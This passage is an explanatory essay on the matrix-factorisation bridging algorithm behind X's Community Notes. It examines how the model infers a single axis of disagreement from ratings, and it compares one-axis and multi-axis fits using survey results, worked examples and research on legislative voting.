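# Bridging algorithms and the one-dimensional model of disagreement

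## How does a bridging algorithm decide who disagrees with whom?

A bridging algorithm ranks or selects content by its approval among people who usually disagree, instead of by total approval. The best-known one runs Community Notes, a programme on the social network X (formerly Twitter) in which volunteers write short notes that add context or corrections to other people's posts. Other volunteers rate each note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful, and the algorithm uses those ratings to pick which notes everyone on X will see under the post. Volunteers need six months of activity on X, a verified phone number and a clean record (*From Birdwatch to Community Notes*, 2026). Twitter started the programme in January 2021 under the name Birdwatch. Meta, the owner of Facebook, now runs a similar programme, which also publishes a note only if people who disagreed in earlier note ratings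 agree that it is helpful (Meta, *Community Notes*).

Ovadya and Thorburn (2023) extend the idea beyond notes. In *Bridging Systems*, they use "bridging" for anything that increases mutual understanding and trust across divides, including face-to-face deliberation. They stress that the aim is not to make everyone believe the same things. Their simplest illustration is a feed in a world with two political parties. Engagement-based ranking, the usual method on social media, puts a post high in a person's feed when similar people like it, regardless of what everyone else thinks. Bridging-based ranking puts the post that both parties like at the top and the most divisive post at the bottom.

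Bridging and majority approval can favor different notes. Suppose 80 Blues and 20 Greens rate two notes. Every Blue and no Green approves of Note A, while 70% of each party approves of Note B. Note A wins on total approval, 80 to 70. A crude bridging rule, which scores each note by the lower of its two party approval rates, gives Note A zero and Note B 70%. Requiring a larger majority does not solve the problem. According to Baxter, Coleman and colleagues in *The Making of Community Notes*, a 2024 interview with the team that built the system, a note in the Birdwatch pilot needed 84% helpful ratings. If 85 Blues and 15 Greens rated Note A, it would meet that threshold with no Green approval.

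*Rescuing Counterspeech* (Peng and Grimmelmann, 2024) explains why approval from both sides matters, using the example of a false claim that group A tends to believe and group B tends to reject. If only group A likes a reply, the reply probably does not correct the claim. If only group B likes it, the reply may be correct, but it will not persuade the people who believe the claim. A reply that both groups approve of probably corrects the claim in a way that its believers can accept. Baxter and colleagues go further, arguing that people with a long record of disagreement tend to agree on a note only when it is accurate. This is an empirical assumption, and the algorithm can rely on it only if it has correctly identified who the opponents are.

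### Sides inferred from ratings

The example of the Blues and Greens skips the hard part because it starts with a list of who belongs to which party. Some systems do have such a list. *Birdwatch* (Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues, 2022), the paper that introduced the Community Notes algorithm, mentions an earlier project that used self-reported Democrats and Republicans on Twitter to rank users by whether members of both parties liked their tweets. Such groups are stipulated, meaning that somebody defines them by a stated rule, such as nationality or declared affiliation, before anyone rates anything.

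X's Community Notes infers the sides from people's ratings rather than from a list, much as Polis, a tool for public consultations, sorts participants into groups by how they vote on one another's statements. Community Notes treats differing ratings of past notes as evidence that two people are opponents, and Baxter and colleagues state that no political axis goes into the calculation. They ruled out using whom people follow or which posts they like because they wanted the algorithm to run entirely on data that anyone could download and check. They also thought ratings more trustworthy than likes, because a rating helps decide whether a note appears, which gives raters a reason to express their real views.

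If the algorithm infers the sides from ratings, users don't have to declare a party and the company doesn't have to decide which divisions matter. But the sides are then whatever divisions show up in the ratings, and it takes some mathematics to see what those are.

### The formula

Picture a table with a row for every rater and a column for every note. Each cell holds a rating: 1 for "helpful", 0.5 for "somewhat helpful", 0 for "not helpful". (The 2022 paper defines the table with ones and zeros only; Birdwatch added the middle answer to its form later.) Nearly all the cells are empty, because nobody rates more than a sliver of the notes. Community Notes fits this table by matrix factorisation, a method that explains a table of ratings by giving each rater and each item a few numbers whose combination predicts each rating. The prediction is

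**predicted rating = global intercept + rater intercept + note intercept + rater factor × note factor**

or, in the notation of Wojcik and colleagues,

$$\hat{r}_{un} = \mu + i_u + i_n + f_u \cdot f_n$$

The global intercept μ is the same for every cell and captures how readily raters in general press "helpful". The rater intercept captures one person's leniency. Someone who likes almost everything has a high intercept, so another "helpful" from that person is little evidence about the note. The two factors are the rater's and the note's positions on an axis. Their product is positive and raises the predicted rating when both are on the same side of zero, and is negative and lowers it when they are on opposite sides. The note intercept captures the part of a note's approval that neither the raters' leniency nor their positions account for.

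The program works out people's positions from their ratings. It starts with arbitrary numbers, then repeatedly compares its predictions with the actual ratings and adjusts all the numbers slightly to reduce the error, a procedure called gradient descent. If two people have given opposite ratings to the same thirty notes, positions on opposite sides of zero can explain the pattern, but leniency cannot, because neither person is stricter across the board. The program can also relate the positions of two people who have rated none of the same notes, as long as a chain of other raters with overlapping notes connects them. The plus and minus signs are arbitrary, since flipping all of them leaves every prediction unchanged. Any label such as "left" or "right" comes from a person who looks at the result afterwards.

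Recommender systems have long used this kind of formula to predict what each person will enjoy, so the product of the factors, which is the personal part of the prediction, is the useful part. Birdwatch subtracts that part and uses the note intercept as a single score for everyone. Wojcik and colleagues point out that this use of the intercept departs from the usual practice.

### Why the penalties differ

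With so few ratings per note, many combinations of numbers would fit the table about equally well. The fit therefore includes regularisation, a penalty that pulls estimated numbers towards zero so that the model does not fit noise. The program minimises

$$\sum_{r_{un}} (r_{un}-\hat{r}_{un})^2 + 0.15\,(i_u^2+i_n^2+\mu^2) + 0.03\,(f_u^2+f_n^2)$$

The first term is the squared error. The other two penalize large intercepts and factors, and the penalty on intercepts (0.15) is five times the penalty on factors (0.03). Wojcik and colleagues chose this ratio deliberately because they worried more about publishing bad notes than about missing good ones. They wanted viewpoint to explain as much as possible before attributing anything to the note itself.

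We can see the effect of this with the Blues and Greens. We place every Blue at +1 on the axis and every Green at −1, assume the global and rater intercepts add up to 0.5 for everybody, and apply the penalties to each rating, as in the formula. A short calculation then gives each note's best-fitting numbers.

| Note | Ratings | Total approval | Note intercept | Note factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
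| A | 80 Blues approve, 20 Greens reject | 80% | 0.01 | 0.48 |
| B | 70% of 80 Blues and 70% of 20 Greens approve | 70% | 0.16 | 0.02 |
| C | Only Blues rate it, and all approve | 100% | 0.08 | 0.41 |
| D | All 80 Blues and all 20 Greens approve | 100% | 0.41 | 0.05 |

Note A wins by majority but has an intercept near zero, because a large factor along the party line explains its ratings nearly perfectly. Note B has less total approval but a much higher intercept, since no position on the axis could produce equal support at both ends.

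The unequal penalties matter for Note C because only Blues voted on it, so the ratings cannot show whether the note is good or merely appeals to Blues. An intercept of 0.5 would explain the votes, and so would a factor of 0.5. Because the intercept is penalized more heavily, the fit makes the factor five times as large as the intercept. With a penalty of 0.03 on both, the two would be equal and the intercept would be about 0.25. The ratio of the penalties hardly matters for Note A, because the Greens' votes distinguish between the two explanations.

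The result for Note C also depends on the raters' positions on the axis. If those Blues had been at +0.5 instead of +1, the same unanimous approval would have given an intercept of 0.21. If they had been at zero, it would have given 0.43, which is more than Note D gets. The closer a rater is to zero, the less of that person's approval the axis can explain. But a position near zero means only that the axis doesn't predict the person's ratings. The person could be a moderate, or could disagree strongly with others in ways the axis doesn't capture.

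### From intercept to publication

In the 2022 version, a note was rated "helpful" if its intercept was at least 0.40, "not helpful" if it was −0.08 or below, and "needs more ratings" if it was in between. The intercepts in the table above can't be compared with these thresholds because the baseline of 0.5 was made up. X's documentation later kept the 0.40 threshold and added a limit on the factor. A note whose factor is 0.5 or more away from zero can't be rated "helpful", however high its intercept. This limit guards against notes that draw very strong support from one end of the axis and just enough from the other.

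Wojcik and colleagues ran the whole fit twice. They first dropped notes with fewer than five ratings and raters with fewer than ten. After the first fit, they compared each remaining rater's early ratings with the provisional statuses and kept only those who had matched at least 66% of the time. They also removed people who had written too many poorly received notes. The two filters together removed roughly half of the raters and half of the ratings, and a second fit on the remaining data determined the final statuses. The inferred axis therefore also affects which raters are included in the second fit, because it shapes the provisional statuses used to select them.

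X has added a good deal since. X's *Update ranking-notes.md* (2025), a change to the public documentation, describes several variations of the model that share the same logic and parameters but use different slices of the ratings. It also describes a higher threshold for notes that attract "incorrect" tags from raters who would not normally be expected to use them. One new rule in it treats the signs of the raters' factors as the two camps. A note becomes "not helpful" if it has at least three raters on each side of zero, neither side's average helpfulness rating is above 0.4, and the mean of the two averages is 0.3 or less. A separate model can hold a doubtful note back for up to three hours while more ratings arrive, and in March 2025 X extended it to take account of ratings on other notes under the same post. X specifies that matrix factorisation always determines the final status. More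 recently, X announced a trial of an alternative it calls the "Gaussian Model", whose notes only a random test group could see at first.

The Digital Democracy Institute of the Americas studied all 1.76 million notes that X had released up to March 2025 and found that more than 90% never reached the public (Fortune, 2025). Not all of these failed for lack of agreement across the axis, because notes with very few ratings also stay unpublished. But the algorithm is also designed to publish few notes. When Wojcik and colleagues plotted intercepts against factors, the notes formed a diamond. Most were polarised and had middling intercepts, while the notes with the highest and lowest intercepts had factors near zero. Baxter and colleagues concede that the diamond is partly a product of the algorithm and that a different regularisation might have produced a star or a curved shape, but they expect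 that most notes would fail to bridge under any version.

### Why X chose one axis

The formula can use more than one axis. Each factor could be a list of two or ten numbers, and the program would multiply the lists entry by entry and add up the results. Wojcik and colleagues chose one number, mainly to avoid overfitting, which means fitting accidental patterns in the data that will not recur.

The data were thin. After 45 weeks Birdwatch had 15,368 notes and 7,544 raters, and the median note had four ratings. Even after the team removed the least-rated notes and the least active raters, the remaining 124,241 ratings filled less than 1% of the cells in a table of 7,088 notes by 3,261 raters. The one-axis model estimates two numbers for each rater and two for each note, about 20,700 in all, which leaves about six ratings per number. A second axis would add another 10,300 numbers and reduce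 that to about four.

When the team added a second factor, the prediction error on ratings held back from the fit fell from .076 to .073. They judged this too little to justify a model that was harder to interpret and replicate, which seems a fair decision for 2022. But the error is an average over all the held-back ratings, so a second axis could still have made a large difference to a small set of notes. That matters because the algorithm decides whether to publish each note separately. The team did not treat the single axis as a finding about society, and wrote that they expected to add dimensions as the contributor base grew.

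They also saw the single axis as an advance over earlier bridging tools such as Polis, which first sorted people into separate groups and then looked for agreement between the groups. A continuous line doesn't require deciding how many groups exist or where one ends, and it can place a rater only slightly to one side.

### The Birdwatch survey of 2021 and 2022

An axis derived from ratings alone might be unrelated to people's actual politics. Twitter tested this before the wider launch by asking users outside the programme what they thought of the selected notes and which party they identified with.

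Wojcik and colleagues ran a pilot survey in August 2021 and two main waves, in December 2021 (7,387 respondents) and April 2022 (15,935). They drew stratified random samples of Twitter users, excluding anyone already in Birdwatch. One group saw a potentially misleading tweet alone and a second saw the tweet with its note, and both then said whether they agreed with the tweet's main claim. A third group saw the tweet and note and said whether the note was helpful. The December wave used 38 notes, drawn from those that at least one of eight candidate algorithms had ranked in its top fifth. The team used the results to choose an algorithm, which they evaluated in the April wave with 46 notes.

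In December, the notes that matrix factorisation picked did better than those picked by the old 84% rule. People who saw the matrix factorisation notes were 41% less likely to agree with the misleading tweet than people who saw no note, compared with 22% for the old rule. Democrats found the matrix factorisation notes about three percentage points more helpful than the baseline notes, and Republicans about ten points more. The larger gain among Republicans would make sense if the old rule had been letting through notes that appealed mostly to Democrats.

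In April, 64% of all respondents found the selected notes helpful, and the notes cut agreement with the tweets by about 26%, with no statistically significant difference between the parties. Although the notes were chosen because they bridge, nearly 80% of Democrats called them somewhat or extremely helpful, compared with close to half of Republicans, a gap of about thirty points. At least 70% of each party found them either helpful or neither helpful nor unhelpful.

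The comparison with the old rule also calls for some caution, because it uses the same December data on which the team picked its winner, and a winner tends to look better on the data used to choose it. The April wave had no notes from the old rule to compare with. The fall from 41% to 26% is consistent with that bias, although the notes were also different and the bar for including them was lower than the bar for publication.

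Even so, the survey is evidence that an algorithm using an axis inferred from ratings, without party labels, selected notes with more appeal across American party lines than a supermajority vote did. Party was a sensible thing to check because, in the pilot, people's responses to notes differed most by ideology or party, and less by age, gender or race. The survey did not measure whether the notes appealed across any other divide, and all the ratings used to train the algorithm came from people in the United States, where a single left–right line summarises political conflict unusually well.

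### What the model takes for granted

Everything after the formula depends on the rater factors, and the case for trusting them rests on three assumptions.

The model gives each person one position on a single axis and uses it for notes on every subject, including elections, wars, vaccines and celebrity gossip. If people divide differently on different subjects, two raters at opposite ends of the axis may be on the same side about the subject of a note. Their agreement about that note is then much weaker evidence than its intercept implies.

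The inferred sides have to be stable. The program re-estimates raters' positions as ratings accumulate, using a table that is almost entirely blank. If a slightly different sample of ratings or a different random start would move many raters to the other side of zero, then who counts as "people who usually disagree" depends more on the particular run of the program than on the raters.

The axis also has to reflect values, but the formula has no term for them. The factor is whichever single number best predicts a person's ratings once leniency is accounted for. It could reflect political outlook, strictness about sources, or a general belief that posts should be left alone. Baxter and colleagues describe published notes as helpful to people across the political spectrum, and in the same interview they explain that the calculation contains no political axis. Both statements can be true only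 if the raters' main disagreements happen to be political.

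## What does a one-axis model get wrong when people disagree along two?

Two people can vote for the same party and still disagree about whether to believe a public health agency. A model with one axis gives each of them a single position, so it can't record both facts. The effect on the note intercept is easiest to see in an invented example small enough to work out by hand.

None of the numbers in this example come from X. Take four equally large groups of raters: left-wing people who trust institutions, left-wing people who distrust them, and the same two groups on the right. Trust is then a cross-cutting divide, meaning that it splits people differently from the main divide, so that allies on one question are opponents on another. Set the global intercept, the rater intercepts and all the penalties to zero, and suppose that the program has learned a left–right axis, with everyone on the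 left at −1 and everyone on the right at +1. The predicted rating is now just the note intercept plus the rater's position times the note's factor. (The intercepts are therefore on the scale of approval rates, not of X's thresholds.)

These people rate three notes. The *agency note* quotes a public health agency. Every trusting rater approves of it, and every distrusting rater rejects it. The *unclear note* is badly written, and a random half of each group approves of it. The *plain note* gives the original date of an old photograph, and 70% of each group approves of it.

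### Lost information

Suppose first that all four groups rate each note in equal numbers. Half of the left and half of the right approve of the agency note, so its best-fitting intercept is 0.5 and its factor is 0. The unclear note gets the same intercept and factor. The model therefore predicts a rating of 0.5 from everyone on both notes, and every prediction is off by 0.5.

Now add a second axis, with trusting raters at +1 and distrusting raters at −1. If $s_u$ and $t_u$ are a rater's positions on the two axes, and $f_n$ and $g_n$ are the note's, the prediction becomes

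$$\hat{r}_{un} = i_n + s_u f_n + t_u g_n$$

The agency note gets a position of 0.5 on the new axis. The model then predicts 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 for trusting raters and 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 for distrusting ones, which matches every rating. The unclear note stays at 0 on both axes, because every group splits evenly on it and no position could explain that. The model therefore needs the second axis to distinguish a note that divides people by trust from one that is merely mediocre.

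But both intercepts are still 0.5. If the platform publishes on the intercept alone, the second axis doesn't change whether either note is published. It would matter only if the publication rule also used a note's position on that axis, for instance by capping it as X already caps the existing factor.

Andreou and Sirivianos (2026), in *Two Fault Lines*, refitted the basic Community Notes model to 212.9 million ratings, once with one axis and once with two. They interpret the second axis as trust in institutions. Among the fifth of notes that divided raters least along the political axis, those nearest the middle of the second axis had an average intercept of 0.79 in the one-axis fit and 0.80 in the two-axis fit. Those furthest from the middle averaged 0.58 and 0.56. The outlying notes score lower in both fits, and some may simply be less helpful, but adding the second axis hardly changes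 the averages. Andreou and Sirivianos conclude that X's present rule would not publish the outlying notes under a two-axis model either. However, the one-axis model does not show that people at one end of the second axis support these notes.

### False agreement

The agency note came out at 0.5 in both models because equal numbers of trusting and distrusting people rated it. Real notes don't get such balanced sets of raters. Suppose 90 trusting and 10 distrusting people rate the note, with each group split evenly between left and right. Then 45 of the 50 left-wing raters approve, and so do 45 of the 50 right-wing raters. On the left–right axis, 90% approval from both sides looks like strong bridging, so the model gives the note an intercept of 0.9 and a factor of 0.

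The two-axis model gives it an intercept of 0.5. The intercept and the trust position must add up to 1 for trusting raters and cancel out to 0 for distrusting ones, so both must be 0.5, however many raters of each kind there are. If the pool is reversed, with 10 trusting and 90 distrusting raters, the one-axis intercept falls to 0.1 but the two-axis intercept stays at 0.5.

| Note | Trusting : distrusting raters | One-axis intercept | Two-axis intercept | Position on trust axis |
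|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agency | 50 : 50 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Agency | 90 : 10 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Agency | 10 : 90 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Unclear | any | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Plain | any | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0 |

This is worse than losing information, because the intercept is wrong and the platform acts on it. With the 90:10 pool, the one-axis model ranks the agency note above the plain note, even though people on both sides of both divides mostly like the plain note. The two-axis model ranks the plain note higher, with no change to the publication rule.

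There is a simple formula for the size of the error. Let $p$ be the share of trusting people among a note's raters, and let $a_T$ and $a_D$ be the approval rates of trusting and distrusting raters. As long as the mix of trusting and distrusting raters is the same on the left as on the right,

$$\text{one-axis intercept} - \text{two-axis intercept} = \left(p - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)(a_T - a_D)$$

The one-axis intercept is just the approval rate among the people who happened to take part, so a one-axis bridging algorithm works as a majority vote on every divide its axis doesn't capture.

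Adding the rater intercepts, which the example sets to zero, would reduce the error for some notes and increase it for others, because intercepts measure leniency and these raters differ in whom they trust. If most notes on the platform cite official sources, distrusting people will reject more notes than trusting people do, and the model will record them as strict. Suppose that trusting raters have approved 70% of all past notes and distrusting raters 30%. Correcting for that leniency cuts the agency note's undeserved lead in the 90 : 10 pool from 0.4 to 0.24. But suppose 90 distrusting people and 10 trusting people rate a note that attacks the agency, and only the distrusting people approve of it. The model counts each approval as more favorable because it comes from a rater recorded as strict, and the undeserved lead grows from 0.4 to 0.56.

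Chance alone can make a pool of raters lopsided when ratings are few. If ten raters come at random from an evenly divided population, the split will be 8 : 2 or worse about one time in nine. More ratings fix that, but not the imbalance from self-selection, since volunteers pick which notes to rate. *Hyperactive Minority Alter the Stability of Community Notes* (2026), which analysed all the notes and ratings that X released between 2021 and 2025, found that the most active contributors are selective about the content they engage with and much more politically polarised than contributors in general. That is evidence of selection by politics, not by trust, so it doesn't show how unbalanced the pools are on a second divide. The near-identical average intercepts in the two fits by Andreou and Sirivianos don't rule out such an imbalance either. In an average, notes that score too high because trusting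 people flocked to them would cancel out notes that score too low because distrusting people did. These errors don't cancel out at a publication threshold, which favours the notes that score too high.

### Which divide becomes the axis

In the example so far, we have assumed that the program learned a left–right axis. In practice, the program puts its one axis wherever that reduces squared error the most, and that position depends on what people have been rating.

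Suppose the four groups have rated 100 notes, each of which splits them completely along either the left–right divide or the trust divide. Without any factor, the model is off by 0.5 on every rating. An axis along the left–right divide removes all the error on the political notes and none on the trust notes, and an axis along the trust divide does the reverse. The program therefore learns left–right if there are 60 political notes and 40 trust notes, and trust if those numbers are swapped. The switch is abrupt and happens at exactly 50 notes of each kind, where both axes and every direction between them fit equally well and the result depends on the program's random starting values.

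The agency note, with its 90 trusting and 10 distrusting raters, has an intercept of 0.9 under the left–right axis and 0.5 under the trust axis. The hundred ratings are the same in both cases, and the score changes because of what other people are rating elsewhere on the platform. A surge in election notes could therefore remove the requirement that trusting and distrusting people agree about vaccines, without anyone at the company deciding on it and probably without anyone noticing.

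Which axis the model fits depends on both the number of notes and how sharply they divide raters. The error that an axis removes grows with the square of the gap between the two camps' approval rates. Suppose 100 political notes get 70% approval from one side and 30% from the other, while 20 trust notes split the raters completely. If every note gets the same number of ratings, a trust axis removes more error than a political one, by a ratio of 5 to 4. A small number of very divisive notes can therefore set the axis for everyone.

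A small number of frequent raters can also pull the model's axis toward the divide that matters most to them. The program adds up the error over ratings, so somebody who has rated thousands of notes counts for more than somebody who has rated ten. Andreou and Sirivianos found that the busiest 10% of raters supplied 61.5% of all ratings, and the busiest 1% supplied 23.1%.

In most countries the two divides would also be correlated to some degree. Suppose that 40 of every 100 raters are left-wing and trusting, 40 are right-wing and distrusting, and the two other combinations have 10 each. If political and trust notes are equally common, the best single axis is neither left–right nor trust. It runs diagonally between them, with left-wing trusting people at one end and right-wing distrusting people at the other. The two smaller groups land exactly at zero, because their politics pulls them one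 way and their trust pulls them the other. (With 60 political notes to 40 trust notes they end up about a quarter as far out as the big groups, so the picture isn't very different.)

In this example, left-wing distrusting people and right-wing trusting people disagree on both divides, but the one-axis model puts them in the same place and treats them all as moderates. It therefore can't explain their split when a partisan left-wing note attracts ratings from 30 people in the first group and 10 in the second. The model gives the note an intercept of 0.75, where a two-axis model would give 0.5.

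### When one axis is enough

The error formula is a product of two parts, so the error is zero if either part is zero. One axis therefore gives the right intercept when a note's raters are balanced on the unseen divide, or when the note doesn't provoke that divide, as with the plain note. The balance has to hold for each note separately. If a platform's volunteers are half trusting and half distrusting overall, that doesn't prevent errors on the vaccine notes when only the trusting half rates them.

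One axis is also enough when the two divides line up. If everyone on the left trusts institutions and everyone on the right distrusts them, left–right and trust are the same split, and the single axis handles the agency note correctly whatever the mix of raters. Partial alignment helps too. In the population with groups of 40, 10, 10 and 40, suppose the agency note again gets 90 trusting and 10 distrusting raters, and the proportions of left and right within each set match those in the population. The diagonal axis then gives the note an intercept of about 0.66, which is too high but much closer to 0.5 than the 0.9 it would get if the divides were unrelated. Most of the remaining harm involves notes that get many of their ratings from the two groups of 10.

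It is hard to establish whether the divides really line up. Andreou and Sirivianos cite research on legislatures by Aldrich, Montgomery and Sparks showing that when parties are strongly polarised, a single dimension can fit the votes well even if the members differ on several underlying issues. Likewise, a good one-axis fit to note ratings might mean that people have one disagreement, or that few of the notes they rated involved any other.

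The damage should be greatest where the divides cut across each other, the note splits people sharply along the divide the model leaves out, and that divide also affects who rates the note. The last two conditions probably tend to occur together. A note about a health agency tends to divide people by trust, and people with strong feelings about health agencies will go out of their way to rate it.

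### Is the strongest divide the one that matters?

A defender of the single axis could accept all of this and reply that bridging is supposed to work across the main conflict in a society, and that the program finds the main conflict. On this view, agreement between left and right is valuable because it is rare, and it remains valuable even if the people who agree are all of a trusting disposition. There is some evidence for the factual half of the argument. *Algorithmic resolution of crowd-sourced moderation on X in polarized settings across countries* (2025) compared 135 million ratings with independent estimates of ideology in 13 countries and found that Community Notes does capture each country's main polarising dimension. (It also found that the system fails "by design" to moderate the most polarising content. That seems to be a price of requiring agreement across the main divide at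 all, and a second axis wouldn't remove it.)

The main divide in a one-axis model is the one that explains the most variation in the ratings people happened to give. Those ratings disproportionately come from a small group of heavy raters and concern topics that were in the news. *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (2025), which describes a project with Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders, explains a note's factor as its slant along "the most salient dimension of disagreement". That dimension may coincide with the most dangerous conflict in a society, but nothing in the formula ensures that it does. Ovadya and Thorburn list it as an open problem how to tell deep political divides from harmless ones, such as the one between librarians and people who like fishing. A program that minimises squared error can't tell them apart, because it uses only how much of the rating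 pattern each one explains.

Another problem with the defence is that a pattern across the whole collection of notes need not hold for each note. Left–right can be the strongest divide across two million notes even if another divide matters more for a particular note about vaccines. *Community Notes by X*, an explainer posted on a discussion forum, similarly objects that consensus between left and right may be a good proxy for quality in some cases, but probably not in many others.

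A bridging algorithm also doesn't have to choose a single divide. Blair, de Raaij and colleagues (2026), in *The Structure of Bridging*, object that any single partition of the participants "may fail to capture important cleavages". They treat every other statement as a divide between the people who approve of it and the people who don't, and they average a statement's bridging score over all of these splits. One of the scores they consider is the lower of the two sides' approval rates. In the example of four equal groups with 60 political and 40 trust notes, with balanced pools, the agency note scores 0.5 on each political split and 0 on each trust split, which averages to 0.3. The unclear note scores 0.5 on every split. This method therefore separates the two notes that the one-axis model can't distinguish, and the weaker divide counts for 40% of the score instead of nothing.

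The strength of the defence therefore depends on the note's subject. When Andreou and Sirivianos plotted notes by topic on their two axes, the notes on immigration, elections and guns spread out almost entirely along the political axis. For those subjects, the strongest divide overall is also the strongest divide on the topic, so a one-axis model requires agreement between people on opposite sides of the topic. Notes on Ukraine and on Israel and Gaza spread about as far along the second axis as along the first, so agreement between left and right tests only roughly half of the disagreement on those subjects.

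## How many axes of disagreement are there in Community Notes ratings?

Political scientists map legislators by their votes, much as Community Notes maps raters by their ratings, and they have argued since the 1980s about how many dimensions the map needs. Their main lesson is that votes can look one-dimensional even when the voters care about many separate things.

### One dimension in Congress, more in Europe

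Keith Poole and Howard Rosenthal developed NOMINATE, the best-known mapping program. It assigns one point to each legislator and two to each vote, one for the outcome if the proposal passes and one for the outcome if it fails. The model assumes that legislators usually vote for the nearer outcome, and the program searches for the positions that make the recorded votes most probable. The analyst has to choose the number of dimensions, by running the program with one, then two, then three, and checking how much each added dimension improves the fit.

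The percentage of votes that a model predicts correctly overstates how well the model works. If 65 of 100 members vote yes, guessing that everyone votes with the majority is already right 65% of the time. Political scientists therefore also measure the share of that guess's errors that the model eliminates. The guess makes 35 errors here, so a model that makes 7 eliminates 80% of them.

In *Dimensions of Politics in the European Parliament*, Hix, Noury and Roland (2005) applied NOMINATE to more than 12,000 votes by over 2,000 members of that parliament and compared the results with those for other assemblies.

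| Assembly | Votes predicted, one dimension | Votes predicted, two | Errors removed, one dimension | Errors removed, two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US House, 1997–98 | 88.2% | 89.2% | 64.4% | 67.4% |
| US Senate, 1997–98 | 88.0% | 88.5% | 64.2% | 66.0% |
| UN General Assembly, 1991–96 | 91.8% | 93.0% | 62.1% | 67.7% |
| European Parliament, 1979–84 | 86.0% | 91.5% | 46.9% | 67.6% |
| European Parliament, 1999–2001 | 87.5% | 89.9% | 51.2% | 60.5% |

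A second dimension adds almost nothing in Congress. Poole and Rosenthal concluded in 1991 that one dimension was "largely (albeit not entirely) sufficient" there, as quoted in *Unfolding-Model-Based Visualization* (2020). In the first elected European Parliament, however, the second dimension removed a further fifth of the crude guess's errors. Hix and his co-authors compared positions on each dimension with party manifestos and lists of governing parties. They found that the first dimension matched left and right, while the second reflected views on European integration and whether a party was in government.

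The weaker dimension can also overtake the stronger one. *Ideology in times of crisis*, which covers European Parliament votes from 2004 to 2019, found that support for the EU replaced left–right as the main dividing line in 2014. A one-axis model would have shown a single axis throughout, even though the meaning of that axis had changed.

### Strong parties make many issues look like one

Aldrich, Montgomery and Sparks (2014), in *Polarization and Ideology*, showed that the results for Congress don't settle how many axes of disagreement there are in the United States. They simulated legislatures of 101 members whose preferences covered from one to twenty unrelated issues. The members belonged to two parties, which differed on at most four of the issues. Each legislature voted on 525 randomly generated proposals, and the researchers then ran NOMINATE on the votes as if they were real.

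The method worked well when the parties did not differ, and one dimension then explained the votes only if there really were few issues. But once the parties stood apart, one dimension explained most votes whether there were one, seven or fifteen issues. A gap of about three times the typical spread of opinion within a party was enough to reproduce the figures for the real Senate. That is not a large gap for the Senate, since even the Senate of 1959–61, perhaps the least polarised since the war, had one of roughly that size.

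As a rough example, suppose the members of each party vary on fifteen unrelated issues, with a variance of 1 on each, and the two parties' averages are 4 units apart on four of those issues. The gap adds 16 to the variance along the line that joins the parties, for a total of 17, while the variance in each of the other fourteen directions is still 1. An analyst would therefore find one large axis and fourteen small ones that are easy to mistake for noise.

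The remedy is to map each party separately, which removes the gap between them from the data. In the simulations, this came close to recovering the true number of dimensions. When Aldrich and his colleagues mapped the parties separately in the real Senate from 1945 to 2010, the supposed trend towards a single dimension disappeared. They concluded that the record looks more like growing polarisation on top of many issues than like a Senate with only one issue. Their conclusion depends partly on the assumption, which they acknowledge, that votes that split a party reach the floor at random, though party leaders have good reason to keep such votes off the agenda.

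Other work on Congress also suggests that the single line is partly a product of the method. *Partition Decomposition for Roll Call Data* (2011) cites a factor model by Heckman and Snyder that needed at least five dimensions to explain the votes fully. *The Dimensionality of Congressional Voting Reconsidered* analysed votes from 1955 to 2008 and found that votes on individual bills usually followed complex patterns. The liberal–conservative line became more dominant as the researchers pooled more bills. The basic Community Notes model also pools notes on every subject into one fit.

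Community Notes also has something like parties. Among raters with at least 50 ratings, Andreou and Sirivianos found two distinct clusters on the main axis and a single continuous spread on the second. Under these conditions, a good one-axis fit is weak evidence of how many disagreements people have. Unlike legislators, though, raters have no party whips, choose what to rate, and each rate only a tiny fraction of the notes.

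### A second axis predicts ratings that the model has not seen

Adding an axis always improves a model's fit to the ratings it was trained on, because the program has more numbers to adjust. With enough axes, NOMINATE could reproduce every vote in a legislature exactly. A fairer test, which Twitter's team also used in 2022, is how well a model predicts ratings that were left out of its training.

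Andreou and Sirivianos ran this test on Community Notes. Their main data set comes from X's public release of 14 June 2026. They dropped notes with fewer than five ratings and raters with fewer than ten, and repeated the filter until it removed nothing more. This left 2.33 million notes, 1.07 million raters and 212.9 million ratings for the fit. They kept X's penalties. The full two-axis fit took about three hours on a single graphics processor.

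X originally used one axis because ratings were scarce, but that reason is much weaker at the current scale. The June 2026 data contain about 31 ratings for each number estimated in a one-axis model and about 21 for each in a two-axis model, compared with six and four in 2022. The table of raters and notes is still almost empty, with about one cell in 12,000 filled, but the typical rater and note now have far more ratings.

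Andreou and Sirivianos compared models with different numbers of axes by hiding 2% of the ratings and calculating the root mean squared error of each model's predictions on the 0-to-1 rating scale.

| Number of axes | Error on hidden ratings | Improvement from the last axis added |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3771 | – |
| 1 | 0.3085 | 0.0687 |
| 2 | 0.2899 | 0.0185 |
| 3 | 0.2892 | 0.0008 |

The second axis improves prediction by about a quarter as much as the first, and the third barely improves it. Across five random choices of hidden ratings, the gain from the second axis ranged from 0.015 to 0.030, so it doesn't depend on one favorable choice. The second axis reduces the error by 6% and the squared error by about 12%. Twitter's team tried a second factor in 2022 and found an improvement of about 4%.

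These four errors come from a smaller data set than the main one. X keeps only its newest release online, and by 5 July that release had shrunk to 55.7 million usable ratings. Before the June file disappeared, Andreou and Sirivianos had tested models with up to two axes on it, and the error fell from 0.2936 with one axis to 0.2784 with two, but they never completed the three-axis run. The evidence against a third axis is therefore weaker than the evidence for a second, and they leave open whether the tiny gain from a third axis is real.

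A smaller weakness is that the program used the hidden ratings to decide when to stop training, which can make a model's error look slightly lower than it is. But the two-axis model ran out of its allotted training time before it met the stopping rule, so its error might have fallen further with more time. There were also about a million hidden ratings, so chance could have had little effect on the measured error.

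Deciding how much improvement justifies an extra axis is still a matter of judgement. Aldrich and his colleagues make this point about legislatures, where the usual rules of thumb and penalties for complexity are somewhat arbitrary. Here the judgement seems easy for the second axis, since adding a third brings only about a twentieth as much improvement as adding the second.

### Why the share of variance proves nothing

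Fitting two axes and comparing how much of the variation in note positions lies along each can be misleading. In the June data the split is 57.4% to 42.6%, which looks like strong evidence for a second disagreement nearly as large as the first.

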